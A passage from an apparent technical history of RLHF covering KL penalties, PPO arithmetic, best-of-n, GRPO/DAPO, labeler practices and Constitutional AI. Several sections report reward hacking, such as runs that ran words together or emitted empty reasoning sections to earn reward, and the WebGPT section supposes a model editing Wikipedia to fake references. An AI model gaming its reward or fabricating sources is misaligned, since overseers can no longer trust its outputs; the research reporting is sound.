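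Other parts of Anthropic's setup, such as a low learning rate, PPO's limit on each update and the decision when to stop, must have kept the policy near its starting point. Anthropic also regularly trained new reward models on responses from recent policies, which extends the range where the scores are valid and so addresses the problem the penalty was meant to contain. But Anthropic did not publish a comparison with the penalty removed, so the only evidence that it was unnecessary is the size of the numbers.

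### The penalty in reasoning models

Since 2025, the main argument about the penalty has concerned models that learn to reason on math and programming problems, where a program checks the answer. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. Its standard form keeps the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the GRPO objective used for DeepSeek-R1 is the same combination of reward and KL penalty that became popular with RLHF. However, in the objective printed in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is a separate term in the loss, whereas the 2019 formula subtracted it from the reward.

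*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training reasoning models at scale, removes the penalty. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from the original, while a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far, so a penalty would hinder its training. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 point for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. This removes much of the original need for a penalty, since the rule doesn't become less accurate when the text before the answer is unfamiliar. Dropping the penalty also saves the computation needed to run the reference model.

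Others have found that they still need the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which applied the method to spatial questions about videos, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that the type of problem may be responsible, so the result doesn't contradict DAPO's success on math. The effect is surprising because such a small coefficient can take so little from the reward. It suggests that the penalty can stabilize training even when it hardly changes which policy is best.

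A checkable answer protects only the part of the output that the program checks, and in the same experiments such a small penalty did not protect the rest. The model sometimes earned full reward for the format while leaving the section for its reasoning empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs contained extra empty sections.

The strongest theoretical argument for keeping the penalty is that it preserves variety. When every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, a policy can earn the maximum by always giving the same correct answer or by spreading its probability over all of them. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, which the reference model writes with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Without a penalty, training might settle on either solution or any mixture of the two. With a small penalty, the best policy keeps the original 3-to-1 ratio, so the solutions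 get probabilities close to 0.75 and 0.25.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* develops this argument. As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. The paper therefore recommends treating the penalty more as a way to choose a target distribution than as a deduction from reward. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives the same filtered model by setting β to 1 and using the log probability that an output would receive positive feedback as the reward. The best policy then gives each output a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times its probability of positive feedback. If feedback is always positive for correct answers and never for wrong ones, only the correct answers remain.

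This result also supports the penalty's critics in one respect. The filtered model never produces a solution that the reference model would never have written, and a correct solution that was extremely rare stays rare relative to the other correct ones. Keeping the old proportions could therefore make it harder to find new ways of solving problems. The theory also describes the best possible policy, and a real training run may stop far from it.

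The leading American laboratories rarely publish their KL penalty settings for current models, so public evidence on large runs comes mostly from teams that release their methods. Their work shows no consensus on using the penalty to train reasoning on problems with checkable answers. The case for it is stronger when the score comes from a learned reward model, as it still does for much of the training on general requests. The original danger remains there, because a policy that drifts far enough will produce text that the reward model cannot score reliably.

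## The optimizer: PPO, its substitutes and best-of-n

The reward model and the KL penalty determine the policy's reward for an output, and an optimizer changes the policy's parameters to increase that reward. The optimizer has proved the easiest part of the method to replace. Both OpenAI papers, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant used PPO, but Sparrow used a simpler algorithm, and the best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning.

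### One PPO update on text

Training proceeds in batches. For the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer of 2020, a batch was 256 posts. The policy writes a summary of each post, and the software records the probability the policy gave to each token. The reward model then scores each finished summary.

The score is added only at the last token, and the reward for every earlier token is just its share of the KL penalty. Both papers also set the discount factor to 1, so the final score counts in full however long the summary is. Reinforcement learning often uses a factor slightly below 1, which shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future.

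PPO next has to work out which tokens deserve credit. For this it uses the value network, which reads the post and the summary so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. If V_t is the prediction just before token t, the surprise at that token is

δ_t = reward_t + V_(t+1) − V_t,

and the token's advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and all later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

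Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. The example in the table is an invented three-token summary with a final score of 0.8, and it leaves out the KL penalty.

| Token | Prediction before it | Reward | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.18 |
| Second | 1.4 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.61 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The second token gets the most negative advantage, because the prediction fell from 1.4 to 0.6 when the policy wrote it. The first token raised the prediction from 1.0 to 1.4, but its advantage is slightly negative because the summary's final score was below 1.0. The method that Paulus, Xiong and Socher used in 2017 would have given all three tokens the same advantage.

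Finally, PPO adjusts the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. For each token it maximizes

min( w·A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where w is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clip function replaces any w outside the range with the nearest limit. The usual ε is 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

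Suppose the third token originally had a probability of 0.10. Raising it to 0.12 makes w equal to 1.2 and increases the objective from 0.20 to 0.24. At a probability of 0.13, w·A is 0.26, but the clipped term is still 0.24, and the formula takes the smaller of the two. Raising the probability above 0.12 therefore doesn't increase the objective, so this token no longer contributes to the gradient.

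Training should instead lower the second token's probability. If it falls from 0.10 to 0.07, the two terms are −0.43 and −0.49. The formula takes the lower, −0.49, which doesn't change if the probability falls further, so there is no incentive to overshoot. If an update meant for other tokens instead raises the probability to 0.13, the terms are −0.79 and −0.73. The formula then takes the unclipped −0.79, so training still pushes the probability back down.

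An update can still push a token's probability ratio past 1.2 despite the clip, because all tokens share the same parameters and a change meant for one also affects others. The clip also resets with each batch, so the policy can drift far over thousands of batches. Because the clip only slows this drift, PPO still needs the KL penalty, which grows with the policy's total distance from the reference model.

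Before the first update on a batch, w is 1 for every token and the clip does nothing. The clip matters only when PPO makes several passes through the batch, as both papers did with four, or splits the batch into pieces and updates after each. WebGPT made one pass, split into 128 pieces. Nakano and colleagues kept the batches so large that each round took hours, mainly so that PPO would clip enough tokens, around 1–2%. With smaller batches, the policy drifted faster at the start and the result depended more on the strength of the KL penalty.

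### What changed between 2019 and 2020

The two papers used PPO in much the same way, except for the value network.

| Setting | 2019 paper | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million |
| Episodes per batch | 1,024 (stories), 512 (summaries) | 512 (1.3 billion parameters), 256 (6.7 billion) |
| Passes through each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ (stories), 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ (summaries) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3 billion), 7 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7 billion) |
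| Value network | Shares the policy's parameters | Separate, starts as a copy of the reward model |

The larger 2020 summarizer trained on half as many episodes as the 2019 summarizers, but its batches were also half the size, so they all went through about 3,900 batches.

In 2019 the value network was an extra output on the policy. Its predictions are poor at first, so training makes large corrections, which also alter the layers that generate text because the parameters are shared. Stiennon and colleagues found that this could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Using a separate value network avoided this problem but required more memory, because the network was as large as the policy.

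A separate value network can also start from the reward model, which has already been trained to score finished summaries. The reward model hasn't learned to score unfinished ones, because it was trained only on scores at the end of the text. When Hugging Face read one reward model's output at every token of a summary, it was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end-of-text marker, and the team found similar negative values mid-summary in every case it examined. The value network therefore starts with a good estimate of the score for a finished summary but has to learn the values for earlier tokens. InstructGPT kept this starting point.

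### Details that the replications brought out

PPO has a reputation for being hard to reproduce. A team led by Hugging Face rebuilt the 2019 code and in 2024 published a reproduction of the 2020 results. The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on OpenAI's data, using four random seeds for each size and the same learning rate throughout. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries. As in 2020, larger models did better, and summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written references nearly 80% of the time.

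The team listed more than 20 details that someone repeating the work has to get right. A few of them show how easily PPO can go wrong without any error message:

- **Dropout.** Many networks randomly switch off some of their units during training. With PPO, the same token then gets a different probability each time the software computes it, so w is no longer 1 on the first pass and the KL penalty is unreliable. Both replications turned dropout off, as the 2019 team had.
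- **The end of the text.** Programmers often use the end-of-text marker to fill up short examples as well, and tell the software to ignore the filler. The model then never learns to stop. The replication used a separate filler token.
- **Unfinished summaries.** The reward model's score means something only at the end-of-text marker. A summary that never reaches one got a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged rambling. The 2020 paper doesn't mention this rule, but OpenAI's released model always finishes within 48 tokens, so the team suspected that OpenAI had used it.
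- **Rescaled rewards.** The 2019 code can divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. In the replication this made summaries shorter and less popular with the judge, although summaries of the same length did about equally well with and without it.

Only the last of these came with a direct comparison of results. The reasons for the others are sound, but this work doesn't show how much each one matters.

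Two of the four runs with the smallest model drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. They had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". By PPO's objective these runs were successful, since their reward was higher than that of the others even after the KL penalty. The likely cause, which a correct PPO implementation can't fix, is the small reward model. It agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the two larger ones.

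The team also found that most tokens in the tuned summaries were still those the pretrained model would have ranked first, with the differences clustered at the beginning and end of the summaries. The pretrained model evidently had much of the skill at summarizing before PPO began.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n is a much simpler way to use a reward model. The language model writes n outputs, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This method needs no further training and has almost nothing to tune. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them makes no difference.

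Best-of-n also limits how far outputs can drift from those of the original model. An output can become at most n times as likely as before, so with 64 samples, a string of nonsense that had one chance in a billion still has at most 64 in a billion. PPO without a KL penalty has no such limit, and in 2019 it produced gibberish.

The formula for the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, follows from the same idea. If everything the model might write for a prompt is ranked by score, each output has a position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Assuming no ties, picking the best of n multiplies the probability of an output at position u by n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen outputs, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

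Best-of-64 sampling produces a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats from the original model, and each doubling of n adds at most 0.7. The reinforcement learning run for the largest WebGPT model stopped at about 12 nats, and best-of-n would need more than 400,000 answers per question to reach that divergence.

The drawback of best-of-64 is that the model has to write 64 answers to every question. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation during training but adds none when the model answers.

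### Why the best WebGPT used no reinforcement learning

Nakano and colleagues tried both PPO and best-of-n on the 175-billion-parameter WebGPT, starting from the same model trained to imitate human browsing. Best-of-64 answers beat the imitation model's in 68% of human comparisons, and the PPO-trained model's answers did so in 58%. On the reward model's scale, these rates correspond to gains of 0.75 and 0.32 points. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its main models.

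They suggest several reasons for the gap. Sixty-four attempts use more computation. The web is also unpredictable, and best-of-n lets the model visit many sites and choose among the results afterward. The reward model had trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n, which may have made it easier for PPO to exploit. And PPO, unlike best-of-n, has settings to tune.

The gains from reinforcement learning and best-of-n weren't additive because both methods optimize against the same reward model and can exploit the same flaws in it. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike, which leaves best-of-n less variety to choose from.

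This test fairly showed which method gave the best answers, but it was a poor way to compare the optimizers at equal computation. If a product can generate only one answer per question, best-of-64 isn't available and PPO's 58% is an improvement. Nakano and colleagues say that reinforcement learning helps when computation at the time of use is limited. They also warn that much of the advantage PPO first seemed to have over imitation disappeared once they tuned the imitation model properly.

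DeepMind ran a similar comparison with GopherCite, a question-answering system that supports its answers with quotations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) reports how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported by its quotation, on two small sets of questions.

| Method | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
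| Supervised, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Again, picking the best of many answers helped far more than reinforcement learning did. Combining the two seems to do worse than picking alone on one question set and better on the other, but each set had only about 120 questions and the margins of error are around 7 points, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

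### Sparrow's simpler algorithm

GopherCite's reinforcement learning used advantage actor-critic (A2C), and Sparrow reused the same scheme. A2C also has a value network and computes advantages. *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* (2017) explains what the value network is for. If every response scores between 4 and 6, an algorithm that uses the raw scores makes all of them more likely and learns only slowly which are better. Subtracting the value network's prediction of about 5 leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates much less noisy.

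A2C lacks the ratio w and the clip. It changes each token's log probability in proportion to its advantage, then discards the batch. PPO makes the same update on its first pass, when w is 1. Sparrow's switch from PPO to A2C was therefore a smaller change than one might assume from the names. It meant that data was no longer reused, which made the clip unnecessary.

Glaese and colleagues chose A2C after trying V-MPO, a more elaborate method that needed more computation without a significant gain. They don't report a comparison with PPO, so Sparrow shows only that PPO wasn't essential, not that A2C is better. They also let the value network share parameters with the policy, which had caused trouble in 2019. Sparrow was partly protected because four fifths of its layers were frozen.

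Unlike WebGPT, the final Sparrow combined reinforcement learning with best-of-n, picking the best of eight candidates for each reply, four written with search results and four without. This combination did best overall on people's preferences and on resistance to users who tried to make it break its rules. Reinforcement learning added little to how well the evidence supported the answers. Raters found 78% of the full system's answers with evidence plausible and supported, against 76% for the supervised model with the same best-of-eight selection, a difference within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning more visibly reduced how often Sparrow broke its rules.

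The combination may have worked here partly because eight candidates leave more room for improvement than 64. Sparrow's training also covered many hostile conversations, where all eight candidates from an untrained model might be bad.

### PPO in 2025 and 2026

PPO's main disadvantage is that a full setup keeps up to four large networks in memory (the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model) and has to generate new text throughout training. Most current alternatives remove at least one of these networks or the need to generate text during training.

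GRPO, the usual choice for training models to reason, drops the value network and replaces its prediction with the average reward within each group of answers to the same problem. In the standard version, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so unlike PPO, GRPO makes no attempt to identify the token where the answer went wrong. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

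GRPO keeps much of PPO, including its clipped ratio. DAPO, which removed the KL penalty, also clips the ratio but raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. DAPO argues that a fixed percentage is a tight limit for rare tokens. With the limit at 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, which makes it hard for training to reinforce an unusual but useful step.

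Other methods go back to plain policy gradients. ReMax replaces the value network with the score of the model's most likely output, much as Paulus, Xiong and Socher did in 2017. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* includes PPO and ReMax as baselines on the Reddit summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, their win rates against the supervised model were within a point of each other for both Pythia and Llama 2. With a reward model as the judge, PPO was 3 points ahead for Pythia and ReMax was 6 points ahead for Llama 2. The value network doesn't seem worth including on a task this short.

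Direct preference methods such as DPO depart furthest from PPO, since they need neither a separate reward model nor new text during training. That made them popular with teams that release open models. The evidence on quality is mixed. Some recent studies using the Reddit data put DPO ahead of PPO. But when Hugging Face trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons in the same order, the scores implied by DPO predicted people's choices less accurately at all three model sizes. The team suspected that DPO's task is harder because it must shift the probabilities of many tokens to represent a preference that a reward model can represent with one number.

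## Collecting the comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues blamed mainly the quality of their human data for the 2019 models' habit of copying summaries from the source text. In 2020 OpenAI changed how it hired, trained and checked its labelers, and later teams kept only some of these changes.

### Why people choose instead of grading

In an earlier version of the 2019 project, labelers rated each output from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice because it also shows how much better one output is. But Ziegler and colleagues found that two good labelers often ranked outputs in roughly the same order while using the scale differently, so the team had to adjust each person's ratings before combining them. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to the changing policy's outputs, so a 7 late in the run didn't necessarily mean the same as a 7 at the start.

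Ratings also made careless work harder to catch. If most outputs deserve a 7 or an 8, someone who gives 7s and 8s without reading will look fairly accurate. But someone who picks one of four outputs without reading will match a careful labeler only about a quarter of the time.

The team's experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. Offering four outputs instead of two made better use of the time a labeler spent reading the prompt. Glaese and colleagues note that two other dialogue systems of 2022, Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3, relied on absolute scores rather than comparisons.

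### Labels gathered during the run

In 2019 OpenAI bought its labels from Scale AI. OpenAI's software sent Scale a prompt with four outputs and got back the number of the best one. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers, using written instructions and about 100 example comparisons by the researchers. It then took questions on which several trusted labelers agreed and mixed them, as tests, into the work of a larger pool of freelancers. Scale removed freelancers who did badly on these tests.

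This check had a weakness because the test questions all used outputs from the original model, and they began to look different from the real questions as the policy changed.

For the main summarization models, labelers worked while the policy was training. Before episode n of a run of two million, the software required

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before the run and N is the final total. Halfway through, the last factor is 0.75, so three quarters of the labels still to come at the start had to be in. If labelers fell behind, training paused. To avoid this, the software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, at equal steps in the number of labels, so that it kept learning from recent outputs.

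Under this arrangement, the software had to gather labels, train the reward model and train the policy at the same time, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. Debugging was slow because the researchers couldn't easily work on one part at a time, and they often had to switch to a fixed dataset to find a fault. Quality control was also harder. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's answers might already have trained the reward model, and the team often noticed a drop in quality only after the run was over.

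The team had expected to need labels during training, so Scale collected all the data under the same time pressure, including the data for experiments that used a fixed dataset.

The team instead proposed batched collection, which keeps the reward model fixed while the policy trains. Labelers then compare outputs from the finished policy, and the team has time to check their work before the next round. Ziegler and colleagues cite earlier dialogue research in which batched and continuous collection worked about equally well in simulation.

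### Closer work with labelers in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues switched entirely to collecting comparisons in batches and managed the labelers themselves. They hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and built their own website for the work. Before writing instructions, the researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed disagreements with a small first group of labelers.

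New labelers went through paid training. For some practice comparisons, they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour, so labelers earned nothing extra by rushing.

Before seeing a post, labelers read the summaries and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This step exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed, because someone who has already read the post can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing. Labelers then compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

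The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from whether the summary captured the essence of the post to whether it matched the post's style. They gave no fixed rule for weighing one quality against another. Labelers were expected to learn how to do this through practice and feedback, and could ask questions in a shared chat room, during office hours or on occasional video calls.

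The team also checked whether labelers' standards drifted by including comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written references in most batches. A change in standards should have changed how often labelers preferred the references, but that rate stayed about the same.

Even well-trained labelers disagreed. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law while they shop for a wedding dress. One summary mentions the dresses and her problems with the bridal party, but wrongly claims that she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other accurately reports her fear of crying but leaves out nearly everything else. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second.

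### How well people agreed

The agreement rates from 2019 and 2020 are not directly comparable. Two people choosing at random among four outputs agree 25% of the time, but with two outputs they agree 50% of the time. A simple correction is

(observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance),

which is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement. The table applies it to the published rates, treating all the figures after 2019 as two-way choices without ties.

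| Who made the choices | Observed | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, cheerful stories: researcher and labeler | 44% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries: researcher and labeler | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| 2019, Reddit summaries: two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| 2020, one well-studied subset: researcher and labeler | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| 2020, the same subset: two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
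| 2020, all training data: researcher and labeler | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT: two training labelers | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Anthropic's assistant: researcher and crowdworker | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The main text of the 2019 paper gives the agreement between researchers and labelers as 38% for stories and 46% for Reddit, but a table in the appendix lists these as the rates between two labelers. The figures here follow the appendix, which lists each pairing separately. They come from 100 questions per task, and those involving researchers have error margins of about 5 points.

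After the correction, the researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 as in 2019, so judging summaries had apparently not become much easier. But agreement between researchers and labelers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.17 to about 0.46, as high as the researchers' agreement with each other. This is good evidence that the closer training worked, although the posts and the models also changed, and the correction compares the two formats only roughly.

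The 77% that OpenAI emphasized covers only pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, where the researchers had done the most labeling. The 73% for all the training data better reflects what the reward model learned from. Across the project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest.

Taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover as many pairs as possible.

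### Screened contractors, crowdworkers and raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Because customers' requests could touch on sensitive or controversial topics, the screening tested how well candidates flagged sensitive text and answered delicate requests, as well as how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. Candidates also named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI aimed for at least 75% agreement and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers, but used its judgment to make the final selection.

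OpenAI also hired a second group of labelers from the same companies. They didn't take the screening test and supplied no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the training labelers did, and also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. So the screening doesn't seem to have been necessary for consistent choices, though its main purpose was to find people who were good at spotting harmful text.

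InstructGPT's labelers were instructed to put helpfulness first when making the training comparisons, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The model was therefore evaluated against a somewhat different standard from the one it was trained on.

Anthropic supervised its labelers much less. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data from many conversations would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. They recruited experienced US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later from Upwork. They looked closely at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. The team guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and writing was easier to check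 than judgment.

Crowdworkers agreed with researchers on 63% of about 320 comparisons, which was poor. Corrected for chance, agreement was about the same as for the 2019 story task. Yet the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model trained on many people's choices can average out their individual mistakes, though not mistakes that most of them share. This averaging may explain why such noisy data still produced a useful assistant.

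DeepMind's raters for Sparrow completed an interactive tutorial and answered comprehension questions about the task. They saw search results beside the answers that used them, so they could check a claim without doing their own research. Glaese and colleagues still found that raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether the evidence supported an answer. DeepMind's policy required paying raters at least a living wage for where they lived, and raters could skip upsetting tasks without penalty.

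### The return of frequent updates

Anthropic revived frequent model updates after the difficulties of 2019. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues released new models to the crowdworkers roughly once a week and collected 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness. In each round, the crowdworkers compared responses from the best recent policies. The team then added these comparisons to the older ones and trained new reward models and policies.

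Anthropic called this "online" training, but it was closer to the batches of 2020 than to the online training of 2019. In 2019 the reward model changed 19 times while a single policy was training. Anthropic trained new models in each round, so crowdworkers talked to finished models and no training run had to wait for their answers. Bai and colleagues don't explain why frequent updates worked for them after causing so much trouble earlier, but the most likely reason is that they separated data collection from training. A week is also long enough to notice a fault that a continuously running system would have trained on.

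Reinforcement learning makes a model's responses more alike, so comparisons between them may become less varied with each round. Anthropic partly countered this by having people talk to several versions of the assistant at once, taken from different rounds and stages of training.

To check whether newer data helped, the team trained two assistants with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One used only comparisons from the start of the project. The other used equal parts of this early data, data from best-of-n models and data from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. The amount of data can't explain the gain, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the weekly rounds from that of the best-of-n data. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved during the project, which would have made the later comparisons better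 for reasons unrelated to the models.

DeepMind similarly alternated between training Sparrow and collecting data. Raters picked the best of several continuations of a dialogue, and others tried to make the model break particular rules. DeepMind added both kinds of data to the training set, trained new reward models and used the improved policy to collect more. A model wrote both sides of these dialogues, so raters also chose between possible user messages.

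### Whose preferences the models learn

The human preferences came from some very small groups. Of the 21 labelers who answered a voluntary survey in 2020, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and 62% were women. Nineteen labelers answered the survey for InstructGPT. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Anthropic surveyed 28 of the workers it had selected, and 68% of them were white. It had tried recruiting internationally on Mechanical Turk but found the quality lower in spot checks.

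OpenAI's developers and customers also influenced InstructGPT. The developers acknowledged that they had written the instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room, so the model learned their preferences too. The customers supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group toward OpenAI's networks. Labelers had to guess what these customers wanted without seeing how they would use the answers. The developers claimed only that the method could align a model with a particular group for a particular application, not that they had chosen the right group.

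An obvious criticism is that about 40 contractors should not set the standard for a product with users worldwide. OpenAI's best evidence in reply is that the second group of labelers had similar preferences, so the model hadn't just learned the tastes of the first. But both groups came from the same companies, so their similarity can't show that people elsewhere would agree. OpenAI also argued that a small team made close communication possible. This is true, and the 2020 results show how much close communication can help, but it helped by teaching labelers to judge as the researchers did. That is mostly harmless for summaries of Reddit posts, but on political or moral questions, high agreement may only mean that the labelers have learned the researchers' opinions.

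A larger and more diverse group would not solve the problem either, because a single reward model reduces people's disagreements to one score. InstructGPT's developers suggested giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, or building models that could adapt to different groups. Researchers later took the second approach when they trained personalized reward models on the 2020 comparisons. InstructGPT's developers had noted, though, that a model built for one group can still affect everyone else.

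Bai and colleagues argued that researchers should not decide alone how assistants behave. They suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could produce a public set of comparisons and represent more of society in its decisions. They wrote that private companies with a financial interest were then making these choices out of public view.

### From human judgments to AI judgments

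Even when comparisons are published, nobody can read tens of thousands of them and work out what they will teach a model. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues) replaced human judgments of harm with those of a language model guided by about ten written principles, a list Anthropic called a constitution.

The method has two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers requests meant to provoke harmful responses. The developers then have the same model criticize its answer according to one of the principles, picked at random, and rewrite it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The model then criticizes this answer as an invasion of the neighbor's privacy and writes a new one advising against it. After several rounds of revision, the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the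 final answers.

The second stage is RLHF in which a language model makes some of the comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a request, and a language model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better follows a principle. Anthropic combined these choices with human comparisons of helpfulness and trained an ordinary reward model on both. So people still judged helpfulness, and their comparisons had also made the original assistant helpful.

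Before relying on an AI judge, the researchers tested several models on 438 pairs of responses in which they had already picked the better one. Large language models did much better when they reasoned step by step before choosing. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would do about as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human choices.

Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. But the comparison somewhat favored the new method. The earlier assistant often avoided sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded it for doing so, while in the new test Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer standard rather than from the AI judge. Still, Anthropic developed the method partly so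 that it could change the standard without collecting new labels, which was one of its main reasons.

Written principles are also easier for outsiders to examine, but someone has to choose them, so the question of whose preferences a model learns applies as much to the people who write the principles as to labelers. Anthropic's researchers picked theirs in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group should revise them. They also warned that automating labelers' judgments could make decisions harder to see.

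By 2025 and 2026, language models were doing much of the judging in published research. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses criteria specific to each prompt, which is a little like giving every request its own constitution. Recent studies that use OpenAI's Reddit comparisons still train on people's choices from 2020, but GPT-4 usually judges the new summaries.

Human comparisons remain useful for open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer. They can also show whether automatic measures can be trusted, as the attorney's ranking of the Icelandic legal summaries did for ROUGE.

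## What WebGPT and InstructGPT added

The 2019 and 2020 models continued or summarized text they were given. WebGPT had to find its own material on the web, and InstructGPT had to handle almost anything OpenAI's customers typed. For both systems, OpenAI paid people to demonstrate the task as well as compare outputs.

### A browser made of text

WebGPT answers questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum whose name stands for "Explain Like I'm Five." One of them asks why society decided that certain words were "bad." At each step, Nakano and colleagues gave the model a written summary with the question, its past actions and the part of the current web page at the cursor. The model replied with one of these commands:

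| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and shows the results |
| Click a link | Opens another page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where a phrase occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write the answer or to reject the question as nonsense or too controversial |

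The software then carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only memory of what it had done. Invalid output had no effect but still counted toward the limit of 100 actions. Browsing stopped when the model ended it, ran out of actions or had collected the maximum length of quotations. The model then received the question and its quotations and wrote an answer with numbered references.

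To prevent copying, the team removed Reddit and Quora from the search results. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or with the Reddit answer used for comparison.

The browser worked on the live web, but the model could only send searches and follow links. Nakano and colleagues explain that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would reward this behavior if the model ever tried it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low but thought that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving those models web access.

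### Why WebGPT needed demonstrations

The 2019 team could start collecting comparisons right away because a pretrained model can attempt a summary if someone adds "TL;DR" to a post. But it doesn't know the command format of WebGPT's browser, so it would produce no answers to compare.

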